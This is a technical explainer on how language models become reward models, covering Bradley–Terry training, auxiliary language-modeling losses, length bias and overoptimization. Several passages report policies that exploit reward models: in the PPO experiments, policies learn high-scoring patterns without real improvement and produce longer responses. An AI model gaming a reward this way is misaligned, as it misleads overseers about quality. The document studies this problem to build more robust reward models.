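# Auxiliary language-modeling losses and hidden-state regularization in reward model training

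## How a language model is turned into a reward model, and how it can fail

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use this number to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Nearly every reward model starts out as a language model, a network trained on a large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then retrain it on human judgements, which can damage some of what it learned from text. One proposed remedy is to add an auxiliary language-modeling loss, which keeps text prediction as a second training objective while the network learns to score. Hidden-state regularization is the broader category, which includes any added objective that constrains the network's internal vectors during retraining.

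Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

### From preference pairs to a score

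The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes a pipeline in which the instruction-tuned model writes both responses and human labellers say which they prefer. Developers use such judgements largely because they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

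A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has two parts, a backbone and a language-model head (LM head). The backbone, a stack of transformer layers, produces a vector called the hidden state at each token position. The LM head, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns a hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

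To make a reward model, developers remove the LM head and put a reward head in its place. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes exactly this swap: a projection layer with a single output replaces the original output layer. In its simplest form the reward head is one vector of weights w and a constant b:

r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

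Here x is the prompt, y the response, and h_last the hidden state at the last non-padding token, usually an end-of-text marker. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it, so only the last one covers the whole response. The reward head isn't pretrained, so its weights start as random numbers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, drew them from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that shrinks as the hidden state has more dimensions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) records the same choice.

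The recipe has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) put a linear predictor on a 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, and *CRISP* (2026) put a randomly initialized one on models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Methods differ in how much they let the backbone change. *CRISP* updated all of its parameters. *OR Else* (2026) froze a one-billion-parameter backbone and trained only a small two-layer head on top, which preserves the pretrained hidden states but also stops them from adapting to the new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an intermediate option that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to them, formed as the product of two thin matrices. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a LoRA correction together with the reward head.

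### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training needs a rule that converts two scores into a prediction about which response people prefer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r_c for the score of the chosen response and r_r for the score of the rejected one. The model gives the probability of the observed preference as

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r))

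Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_c) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_c − r_r))), which is the logistic function σ applied to the difference r_c − r_r. Training should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

L_reward = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the untrained head gives the chosen answer 0.4 and the rejected answer 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the true preference a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The gradient raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, with a strength equal to the probability on the wrong outcome, here 0.69. Some steps later the scores might be 1.5 and 0.3. The probability is then 0.77, the loss is 0.26, and the gradient's strength has fallen to 0.23. Equal scores would give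 a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

Adding 100 to both scores changes none of these figures, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss also does not determine how scores for different prompts relate. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once because the model tends to overfit with further passes.

### One label for two long responses

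The Bradley–Terry loss extracts very little information from each example. A pair of 300-token responses has one binary label, which carries at most one bit of information about what people want. Next-token prediction on the same text would provide 600 targets, each from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

Two losses of the text-generating kind recur throughout this subject. Both need the LM head, and both use the probability π(y | x) that the language model assigns to a response, which is the product of its token probabilities. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss raises the probability of a target response y token by token:

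L_SFT = −Σ_k log π(y_k | x, y_1 … y_(k−1))

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps the Bradley–Terry form but computes the scores without any reward head. The score of a response is the log-ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed reference model π_ref, scaled by a constant β:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

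Each pair still has only one label, but the gradient now enters through the prediction at every token of both responses. In a standard reward model, it enters only at the last token and reaches earlier positions through their effect on the final score.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how well reward models score unfinished responses. Standard reward models built from seven different language models picked the chosen response in 84% to 94% of held-out pairs. When the score was taken at the midpoint of each response instead, accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to chance. Only a small part of this drop came from having less text to judge. Adding two loss terms that tie intermediate scores to later ones, with the same data and backbones, raised midpoint accuracy to between 58% and 89% and barely changed the accuracy of the final score. The first half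 of the response already contained useful information, but the standard loss didn't train the network to make it available that early.

Such an undemanding loss also lets the model learn shortcuts. In an example from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 80% of the chosen responses are the longer ones, so a model that only counts tokens is right 80% of the time. A stock opening such as "Sure, here is the response:" can also become a shortcut if it appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

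Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) documented length bias in practice in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three preference datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and trained language models with it. On web question-answering, these models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while models trained with the learned reward model did so in 58%. On dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models too and may share the bias toward length, so the near-tie is weaker evidence about real quality than about how little the reward models added beyond length.

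Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their data, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found a length bias in every one, though several of the newer models had overcorrected and penalized correct answers for being wordy. Accuracy also dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias redirects optimization toward others, because reward models depend on several correlated cues. If so, that is a reason to prefer methods that improve the underlying features in general over patches for each known flaw.

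### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. In-distribution accuracy uses pairs from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy uses pairs from a different source, and it is more informative because a shortcut that works in one dataset may fail in another. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection, and tested OOD accuracy on three separately built benchmarks.

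"Different" can mean several things. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separate changes of wording, such as paraphrase or translation, from changes of domain, such as moving from general chat to mathematics. They also work out why the hidden states matter so much for what happens on new data. Hold the backbone fixed and take one training step on a single pair. The score of some other, unseen response then changes by

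Δr = η · g · ⟨h_new, h_c − h_r⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is the strength of the push (0.69 at the start of the wine example), and the brackets denote the inner product of the unseen response's hidden state with the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. An unseen response gains if its hidden state lies in the same direction as that difference. If the difference mostly reflects helpfulness, helpful responses gain everywhere. If it mostly reflects length, long ones do.

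An experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this. They trained models on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases with different words. Models with a reward head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly because good hidden states let them generalize to new wording. Models that took their scores from token probabilities, as DPO does, got only about 2% right because those scores were tied to particular tokens. However, the equation assumes a fixed backbone. Ordinary reward training updates the backbone, so it can change the features that make this generalization possible.

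### Optimizing against an imperfect score

A reward model that ranks test pairs well can still fail in use, because use puts pressure on it. The simplest form of pressure is best-of-n selection: the language model, called the policy in this setting, writes n responses and the one with the highest score wins. The other common form is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. PPO normally maximizes the score minus a penalty:

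r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Averaged over responses, the penalty term is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from that of the reference model, usually the model the policy started from. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes an implementation that applies the score only at the last token and a share of the KL penalty at every token. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the main reason for the penalty is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

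In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimized harder against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models' scores are the proxy reward. When they optimized policies against the proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose for a time and then fell. Overoptimization begins at the point past which further optimization no longer improves the gold reward, or harms it.

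For best-of-n the gold reward followed a simple curve. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

R_gold(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are now fitted constants, and β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, so a reward model with a smaller β tolerates more optimization before it misleads. PPO gave a different curve with the same rise and fall. The KL penalty did not help in the way one might hope: it worked like stopping the training early, and gave no better gold reward at a given distance from the start. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. It does suggest that the remedy has to come at least partly from the reward model.

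Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward in their experiments, but the reward rises slowly with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew in line with the square root of log M, which increases only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that five-hundredfold increase in data. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fits badly.

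The same preference pairs might yield a reward model that is more accurate on unfamiliar data and harder to exploit if the LM head stayed in place and kept training alongside the reward head. The standard conversion discards the LM head and, with it, the only training signal that covers every token. Preference model pretraining already used that signal in 2021. Yang and colleagues revived the idea in 2024 with their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), partly because they were concerned that a randomly initialized reward head distorts the pretrained features.

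## Language-modeling losses in preference pretraining and answer verifiers

In 2021, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic each added a text-prediction loss to the training of a scoring model. OpenAI's team was building a checker for arithmetic solutions, while Anthropic's wanted to learn general preferences from fewer human comparisons. Both reported that the added loss helped, although they applied it to different kinds of text and tested it in different ways. Later groups adopted Anthropic's method, some without testing it again.

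### A verifier that still predicts text

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) worked on school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. Language models of the time often made one mistake midway through a solution and could not recover from it. The team therefore had one model, the generator, write many solutions and used a second model, the verifier, to pick one. A verifier does the job of a reward model in best-of-n selection, but it learns from right-or-wrong labels on single solutions rather than from preference pairs.

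Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models, mainly with 6 and 175 billion parameters, and a dataset with 7,500 training problems. They first trained the generator for two passes on human-written solutions, because further passes made its samples less varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution was labelled correct if its final answer was right, so some solutions with faulty reasoning were labelled correct. They then trained the verifier for one pass on these labelled solutions.

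The verifier kept its LM head, whose raw output for each token in the vocabulary, before conversion to a probability, is called a logit. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verdict and computed the verifier's prediction v at position t from that token's logit z:

v_t = a · z_t + b

Only the scale a and the shift b are new parameters. All the other logits remain free to predict text.

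Training minimized the unweighted sum of two losses. The verification loss was the squared difference between the verifier's prediction and the solution's label at every solution token. The language-modeling loss was the next-token prediction loss on the original human-written solutions. Neither loss included question tokens. The team mixed the two kinds of data in equal amounts, and since there were 100 generated solutions for every original one, the verifier was trained on each human-written solution about 100 times in its single training pass.

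Both losses therefore give a training signal at every token. Cobbe and colleagues tested the two choices separately. A verifier that predicted correctness only at the end of the solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted, while the token-by-token verifier overtook it and was still improving late in training. They also compared the joint objective with the verification loss alone and called the joint objective "a strict improvement". They reasoned that a better grasp of how solutions read should help the verifier tell them apart. This fits their finding that verifiers worked slightly better when they started from the trained generator instead of the original language model.

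The comparison is limited evidence about reward models. The results are shown only as a pair of curves, with no numbers in the text, and the test solutions came from the same kind of generator as the training solutions, so the comparison measures only in-distribution performance. Overfitting was also a general problem in this setting, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the end-of-solution verifier to about the level of the token-by-token one. The language-modeling loss may have helped partly by reducing overfitting too, and the experiments do not separate this effect from a better grasp of language.

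The joint objective did not make the verifier hard to exploit either. With 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter verifier and generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. Accuracy rose until about 400 candidates and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern, called overoptimization.

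### Preference model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed preference model pretraining (PMP), a stage between ordinary language-model pretraining and training on the human preference data of interest. Careful human comparisons are expensive, so a preference model, their term for a reward model, often has only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs to learn from. PMP first trains the model on rougher judgements from the public internet, which contains millions of them in the form of votes and corrections.

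They built the pairs from three sources:

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, based on upvotes and on acceptance by the asker |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | Of two comment threads that differ only in the last comment, the one whose last comment has more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism, compared with the vandalized version |

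The Stack Exchange score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the answer was accepted. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 + 1 = 4, and an unaccepted one with 15 upvotes also scores 4, so they would not form a pair. The Mix, which combines all three sources, is about 70% Stack Exchange.

Askell and colleagues ran this stage on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for one pass over the data, and then fine-tuned them on smaller sets. These included human-ranked summaries, the HellaSwag test of commonsense story continuation, and five datasets of moral judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP on the Mix clearly improved models above roughly one billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Because the forum data had little in common with most of the final tasks, these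 gains suggest that the models had learned something fairly general about better and worse text.

*WorldPM* (2025) later studied how preference training scales with forum-vote data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, a question the 2021 experiments had left open. It found that training on Stack Exchange transferred best to other domains.

### The four-way comparison

Two technical changes improved the transfer from PMP to the final task. One was a special token at the end of every text, from which the model predicts the score. The other was a language-modeling term in the loss:

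L_total = λ · L_PM + μ · L_LM,good

L_PM is the Bradley–Terry loss, which Askell and colleagues write in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)). L_LM,good is the next-token loss on the whole "good" sequence of the pair, including the question or the earlier comments. Askell and colleagues kept this context in the loss even though they found, in separate experiments on pure imitation, that training on the response tokens alone worked significantly better.

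To find out what each term contributed, they compared four ways of preparing a model before fine-tuning:

| Preparation | λ | μ | Outcome after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PMP | – | – | Baseline |
| Preference loss only | 1 | 0 | Better than the baseline with few fine-tuning pairs, later worse |
| Language-modeling loss only | 0 | 1 | Similar to the baseline |
| Both losses | 1 | 1 | Consistently better than the baseline |

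The published curves show models pretrained on Reddit and then fine-tuned on summaries and on HellaSwag. Askell and colleagues report similar results on all their other datasets. In the caption to the curves, they describe the preference loss alone as typically worse than no PMP at all, which is a stronger criticism than they make in the main text.

The third row rules out the simplest explanation, that the model benefits from reading more forum text, because the language-modeling loss was useful only in combination with the preference loss. Language modeling alone also ranked responses poorly. On summaries and HellaSwag, the same two tasks as in the published comparison, ranking responses by their probability under a model trained to imitate good examples did far worse than using a preference model. The benefit of the language-modeling loss must have come through the features that the two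 losses share.

Askell and colleagues hypothesized that a model trained only on preferences tends to pick up "trivial" cues, such as text length or the frequency of certain tokens, which predict votes on one forum but do not carry over to other tasks. They suggested that the second loss pushes the model towards features that have more to do with language. Their hypothesis resembles the argument that later motivated GRM, but in 2021 it was a guess made after seeing the curves. The team did not measure how much each model relied on length or token frequency.

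All four groups of models used both losses, with λ = μ = 1, in the later fine-tuning. This keeps the comparison of pretraining methods uniform, but no model in the experiment was trained entirely without the language-modeling loss. The results therefore show that the loss helps during a long pretraining stage on millions of noisy pairs, but not whether it helps in the final training on human preferences, where most later methods use it.

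Fine-tuning every model the same way also allows another explanation for why the preference loss alone did poorly. During PMP, those models' backbones changed without being trained to keep predicting text, so their language-modeling loss had probably risen. Fine-tuning then added the language-modeling objective back at full weight, and some of the training may have gone into relearning text prediction instead of learning the new preferences. Fine-tuning a version on preferences alone would have tested this.

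### When the "good" sequence is a bad text

The description of L_LM,good as imitation of good text needs a correction for most of these experiments, because Askell and colleagues had changed the format of the pairs. From every ranked pair, with A better than B, they made two new ones by adding labels:

GOOD:A > BAD:A

BAD:B > GOOD:B

In binarization, the model is given one answer paired with a correct label and with an incorrect label, instead of two different answers. It must give the higher score to the version with the correct label.

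They used binary rather than ranked pretraining because it transferred better, by about 5 percentage points of accuracy at 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points at 5,000. They thought this was because a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order that it has to unlearn when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this explanation with made-up symbols in an arbitrary order. Pretraining on a mildly scrambled order helped the model learn the true one, but pretraining on a badly scrambled order was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on a split into a good half and a bad half did about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order.

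Binarization changes the language-modeling loss so that half of its targets are the less popular answers, correctly labelled as bad. Suppose the question is how to descale a kettle, and the more popular answer recommends diluted vinegar while the less popular one says to buy a new kettle. The loss then trains the model to predict both "good" sequences, which are "GOOD:" followed by the vinegar answer and "BAD:" followed by the advice to buy a new kettle. The model therefore learns what better answers look like after "GOOD:" and what worse answers look like after "BAD:".

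The two losses turn out to have a common target in this format. Write t for a text. Better and worse texts are equally common in the data, so Bayes' rule gives the odds that t is one of the better ones as

log[ P(GOOD | t) / P(BAD | t) ] = log p(t | GOOD) − log p(t | BAD)

The language-modeling loss trains the two probabilities on the right. The preference loss, applied to pairs of the form GOOD:t and BAD:t, is lowest when the score difference r(GOOD:t) − r(BAD:t) equals the log-odds on the left. A perfect preference model could therefore be derived from a perfect language model of labelled text.

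In practice the label has little influence on the language-modeling loss. Knowing which of two equally likely labels applies can lower the expected total loss on a text by at most log 2, about 0.69, whereas a 300-token answer with a loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 600. Almost all of the gradient therefore comes from predicting ordinary text, good and bad alike, which is consistent with the finding that this loss achieved nothing by itself. The 2021 result is better evidence for continuing to predict text in general than for imitating the preferred response, as most later methods did.

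### The recipe in 2023

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, carried the language-modeling term over to ordinary reward training. They trained an English reward model on 160,000 preference pairs, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and a Chinese one on pairs they commissioned from annotators. Their loss adds the language-modeling loss on the preferred response to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a coefficient β_rm that they set to 1 throughout, and the two losses share a backbone. The printed formula adds the log-likelihood instead of subtracting it, so minimizing the loss as written would make the preferred response less probable, but their description makes clear that they meant the opposite.

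Zheng and colleagues never trained a reward model without the language-modeling loss, so their work shows only that its use had spread and that it does not remove the usual faults. In the test pairs where the Chinese model's scores differed most from human preferences, the model had given the higher score to noticeably longer answers that contained fabricated facts. The English model gave lower scores to answers that honestly admitted missing information. Under a basic version of PPO, the policy learned patterns that earned unusually high scores, but human judges rated its answers no better. Its responses also grew longer, even though length is one of the "trivial" features that the loss was supposed to discourage.

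Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, did run the comparison. They trained reward models for particular audiences in two steps, first on general preferences and then on those of one domain. For the general step they used the loss L_ranking + μ · L_LM,good, where the language-modeling term covers the prompt and the preferred response. The training pairs came from a collection of about 91,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested on held-out pairs from that collection and on two sets that the models had not trained on: WebGPT, with answers written by a model that could search the web, and GPT-4-LLM, with answers from three models graded by GPT-4. The base models were LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

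| Base model | μ | Same source as training | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 90.8 |
| LLaMA | 0.1 | 72.2 | 59.3 | 87.7 |
| LLaMA | 1 | 71.5 | 57.8 | 90.3 |
| Alpaca | 0 | 71.1 | 64.0 | 91.3 |
| Alpaca | 0.1 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 90.4 |
| Alpaca | 1 | 70.9 | 59.8 | 89.2 |

The language-modeling loss made almost no difference in-distribution but lowered accuracy on both unfamiliar sets, with the larger drop on WebGPT. The WebGPT test set has at most about 980 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points or more. LLaMA's 6.2-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise, and Alpaca's results follow the same order. When Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA on all the general datasets together, including WebGPT's own training pairs, the drop shrank to about one point.

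Cheng and colleagues also tested a setup close to the 2021 protocol, using the language-modeling loss in the general step and then training on a new task. For the new task, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 prompts as a researcher, a manager, an entertainer and a poet, and in each of these four domains they treated the answer written in that role as the preferred one. LLaMA models that had used μ = 1 in the general step were 0.4 to 2.6 points less accurate on the new preferences in all four domains than models that had never used the loss, and 10 to 20 points less accurate on GPT-4-LLM. They suggest that text prediction on the first dataset had moved the model away from the kind of text found in the other.

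They recommended using the loss only in the second step, with a weight of 0.1, because they judged from their training curves that this preserved general preferences with almost no drawback. The final figures support this less strongly. For LLaMA, a weight of 0.1 changed accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests by less than half a point in every domain. A weight of 1 raised helpfulness accuracy by up to 1.6 points, but in the business domain it lowered accuracy by more than 5 points on the preferences that the model was supposed to learn.

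Several differences could explain why this result conflicts with that of Askell and colleagues. Their 2021 models were trained on millions of pairs from varied forums, with the language-modeling loss applied to both good and bad texts. Cheng and colleagues used fewer than 200,000 pairs, and for the figures in the table they applied the loss only to the preferred replies from one dialogue collection. Learning to predict text from such a narrow source may fit the model to that source's style instead of preserving what it had learned about text in general. The weights on the language-modeling loss may also have been too high. Cheng and colleagues write this loss as a sum over all tokens, so for a text of a few hundred tokens it would be much larger than a preference loss that starts near 0.69, even when multiplied by 0.1.

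### GRAM: text prediction on unlabelled responses

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) returns to a separate pretraining stage but uses no preference labels in it. GRAM is a generative reward model, so it has no reward head. It reads an instruction, a prompt and two responses, then uses its ordinary LM head to predict the token "A" or "B" for the better response. To score a single response, the model compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the scored response is better.

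Before GRAM learns to choose, it learns to write. In this stage the model receives only the prompt and has to produce both responses, one after the other:

L_pre = −log π(y_a, y_b | x) = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

The term −log π(y_a | x) is an ordinary SFT loss, which Wang and colleagues added because the responses may come from a different model and so may not match what the trained model would write. The other term trains the model to predict one response from the prompt and the other response, which they think gives it some knowledge of how responses to the same prompt differ. They arrived at the loss by assuming that the conditional probabilities of the two responses capture the features that would help a model judge. This argument motivates the loss but does not prove that it produces the right features. As with the binarized data of 2021, the model learns to predict both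 the better and the worse responses.

In the preference stage, GRAM trains on labelled pairs with label smoothing, which assigns a small share ε of the probability to the wrong answer. Let d be the logit of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. Because log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, the smoothed loss simplifies:

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d) = −log σ(d) + ε · d

This is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for large margins. The Bradley–Terry loss alone keeps falling as the margin d grows, but this loss reaches its minimum where σ(−d) = ε. Wang and colleagues chose ε = 0.1, which puts the minimum at a margin of about 2.2.

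GRAM was trained on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, with response pairs from the same collection serving as unlabelled data once their labels were hidden. The main out-of-distribution test was RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a standard reward model scored 74.1%, a plain generative one 80.0%, and GRAM 85.1%. The switch to a generative format therefore accounts for 5.9 points of GRAM's 11-point lead over the standard model, and the response-writing stage and label smoothing together account for the other 5.1.

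Removing the response-writing stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. Keeping the SFT term but dropping the prediction of the second response lowered it by 1.9, so ordinary text prediction on single responses accounts for roughly half of the stage's benefit. More unlabelled data generally helped, with the largest gains in the first 200,000 examples. Models that skipped the preference stage also did comparably well, which is less surprising because they started from an instruction-tuned model that could already compare two answers when prompted.

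The choice of text mattered here too. Wang and colleagues adapted models to judging summaries with 5,000 labelled pairs. A model without the response-writing stage reached 56.5%. Adding that stage with 100,000 general examples, from which they had removed everything related to summaries, raised this to 67.4%, and using summaries instead raised it to 74.7%. The larger gain from summaries is consistent with the drift away from other kinds of text that Cheng and colleagues suspected.

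GRAM trains on text prediction and preferences in separate stages, with text prediction first. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with a reward head and an added SFT loss, following GRM's approach. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the SFT loss raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74.1% to 77.4% and in-distribution accuracy from 69.3% to 72.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered RewardBench accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2% and in-distribution accuracy from 68.3% to 65.6%.

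## The two-headed reward model of 2024: architecture, losses and weights

GRM, which Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, trains text prediction and preference scoring at the same time on the same preference pairs, so it needs no separate pretraining stage or extra data. It keeps the LM head beside a new reward head and applies a small text-generation loss to the LM head to limit how far reward training moves the backbone from its pretrained state. Wang and colleagues borrowed this approach for their comparison.

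A randomly initialized reward head can distort pretrained features. With a linear head, the gradient that reaches a response's last hidden state is a multiple of the head's weight vector w, so early updates push the hidden states in an arbitrary direction. Freezing the backbone prevents this but underfits when preference data are plentiful. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues ask whether a reward model can keep the advantage of pretrained features while all of its parameters train. They propose keeping the hidden states usable for text generation throughout training. They also derive the added losses from an adversarial objective, in which the reward model trains against a policy that seeks high scores.

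The slides place GRM between scalar reward models, which output only a number, and generative ones such as GRAM. In use, GRM is a scalar model because the reward head alone produces the score, and a developer can ignore the LM head.

### One training step

The total loss is a weighted average of the Bradley–Terry loss and a text-generation loss, L_reg:

L_total = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_reg

The weight α is 0.01 by default. Yang and colleagues use the SFT version of L_reg unless they state otherwise. With that version, one step on one preference pair goes as follows.

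1. Join the prompt to each of the two responses and run both sequences through the backbone. This gives a hidden state at every token position.
2. Apply the reward head to the hidden state at the last non-padding token of each sequence. The two outputs, r_c and r_r, give the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Apply the LM head to the chosen sequence, starting at the last token of the prompt. Each hidden state predicts the token after it, which gives a log-probability for every token of the chosen response. Their sum is log π(y_c | x).
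4. Compute L_reg from this sum, combine the two losses, and backpropagate once through both heads and the backbone.

The prompt's own tokens do not count towards L_reg, unlike in the 2021 preference model pretraining, where the loss covered the whole "good" sequence.

The gradients from the two heads add up in the backbone. Write m for the margin r_c − r_r, and s for −log π(y_c | x), the total text-prediction loss on the chosen response. Then

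∇L_total = −(1 − α) · σ(−m) · ∇m + αβ · σ(βs) · ∇s

where β is a constant inside L_reg, set to 0.1. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry gradient, whose strength falls to 0.02 at a margin of 4. The second term makes the chosen response more probable and hardly fades at all. On pairs that the model already separates well, most of what remains of the training signal is therefore text prediction.

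The two heads share a backbone but use different positions in a sequence. The reward head computes the score from the hidden state at the final token. No token follows it, so the text-generation loss has no target there. That loss affects the final hidden state only indirectly, through the layer weights shared by all positions and the information the final position draws from earlier ones. When the text-generation loss is the SFT loss, it has no term for the rejected response.

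### Three text-generation losses and their memory needs

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of L_reg. The first is the DPO loss itself, computed with the LM head. Dropping the reference model gives the second, and dropping the rejected response as well gives the third:

L_DPO-noref = −log σ( β log π(y_c | x) − β log π(y_r | x) )

L_SFT = −log σ( β log π(y_c | x) )

Each deletion saves memory:

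| L_reg | Extra model in memory | Responses the LM head must process |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A frozen reference model | Chosen and rejected |
| DPO without reference | None | Chosen and rejected |
| SFT | None | Chosen only |

The reference model is the instruction-tuned model from which training started. A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than a quarter of the memory on the graphics cards in these experiments. The reference probabilities never change, so an implementer can avoid keeping this copy in memory by computing them once before training and storing two numbers per pair. With LoRA, an implementer can instead temporarily turn off the learned correction and run the original model.

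The LM head's output also takes up memory. Google's gemma-2b-it, the smaller of the two main base models, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the logits for a 1,000-token response take up half a gigabyte at 16 bits each. The SFT loss requires these logits for one response per pair, and the two DPO losses require them for both responses.

The three losses also train the backbone differently. At the first step the trained model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero and the loss is log 2, which is only 0.007 after multiplying by α. The gradient weakens further as the LM head learns to separate the two responses. The DPO loss also lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one, so it is as much a second form of preference learning as a way to preserve text generation, whereas the SFT loss trains only text prediction.

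Without a reference model, summing log-probabilities over tokens makes the loss depend on how long and how predictable each response is. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and each token has a log-probability of −1.5. The totals are −450 and −150. With β = 0.1, their scaled difference is −30, which gives a loss of about 30 and a full-strength gradient. If the shorter response is the chosen one, the scaled difference is +30, and the loss and gradient nearly vanish. Most of the gradient therefore comes from pairs in which people preferred the longer or less predictable response. A reference model cancels this imbalance at the start of training.

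Yang and colleagues made the SFT loss the default because it was the most stable of the three losses in their accuracy tests and needs the least compute.

### The SFT loss inside a logistic function

Unlike an ordinary SFT loss, GRM's SFT loss multiplies the log-probability by β and passes it through −log σ. This looks odd because the logistic function is usually used to compare two quantities, and here there is only one.

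For example, a chosen response of 200 tokens at 1.5 nats each has a log-probability of −300, or −30 after multiplying by β = 0.1. The loss is then log(1 + e³⁰), which is almost exactly 30, and with α = 0.01 it contributes 0.30 to the total. The Bradley–Terry loss at a margin of 0.5 is 0.47, so the two terms are of similar size.

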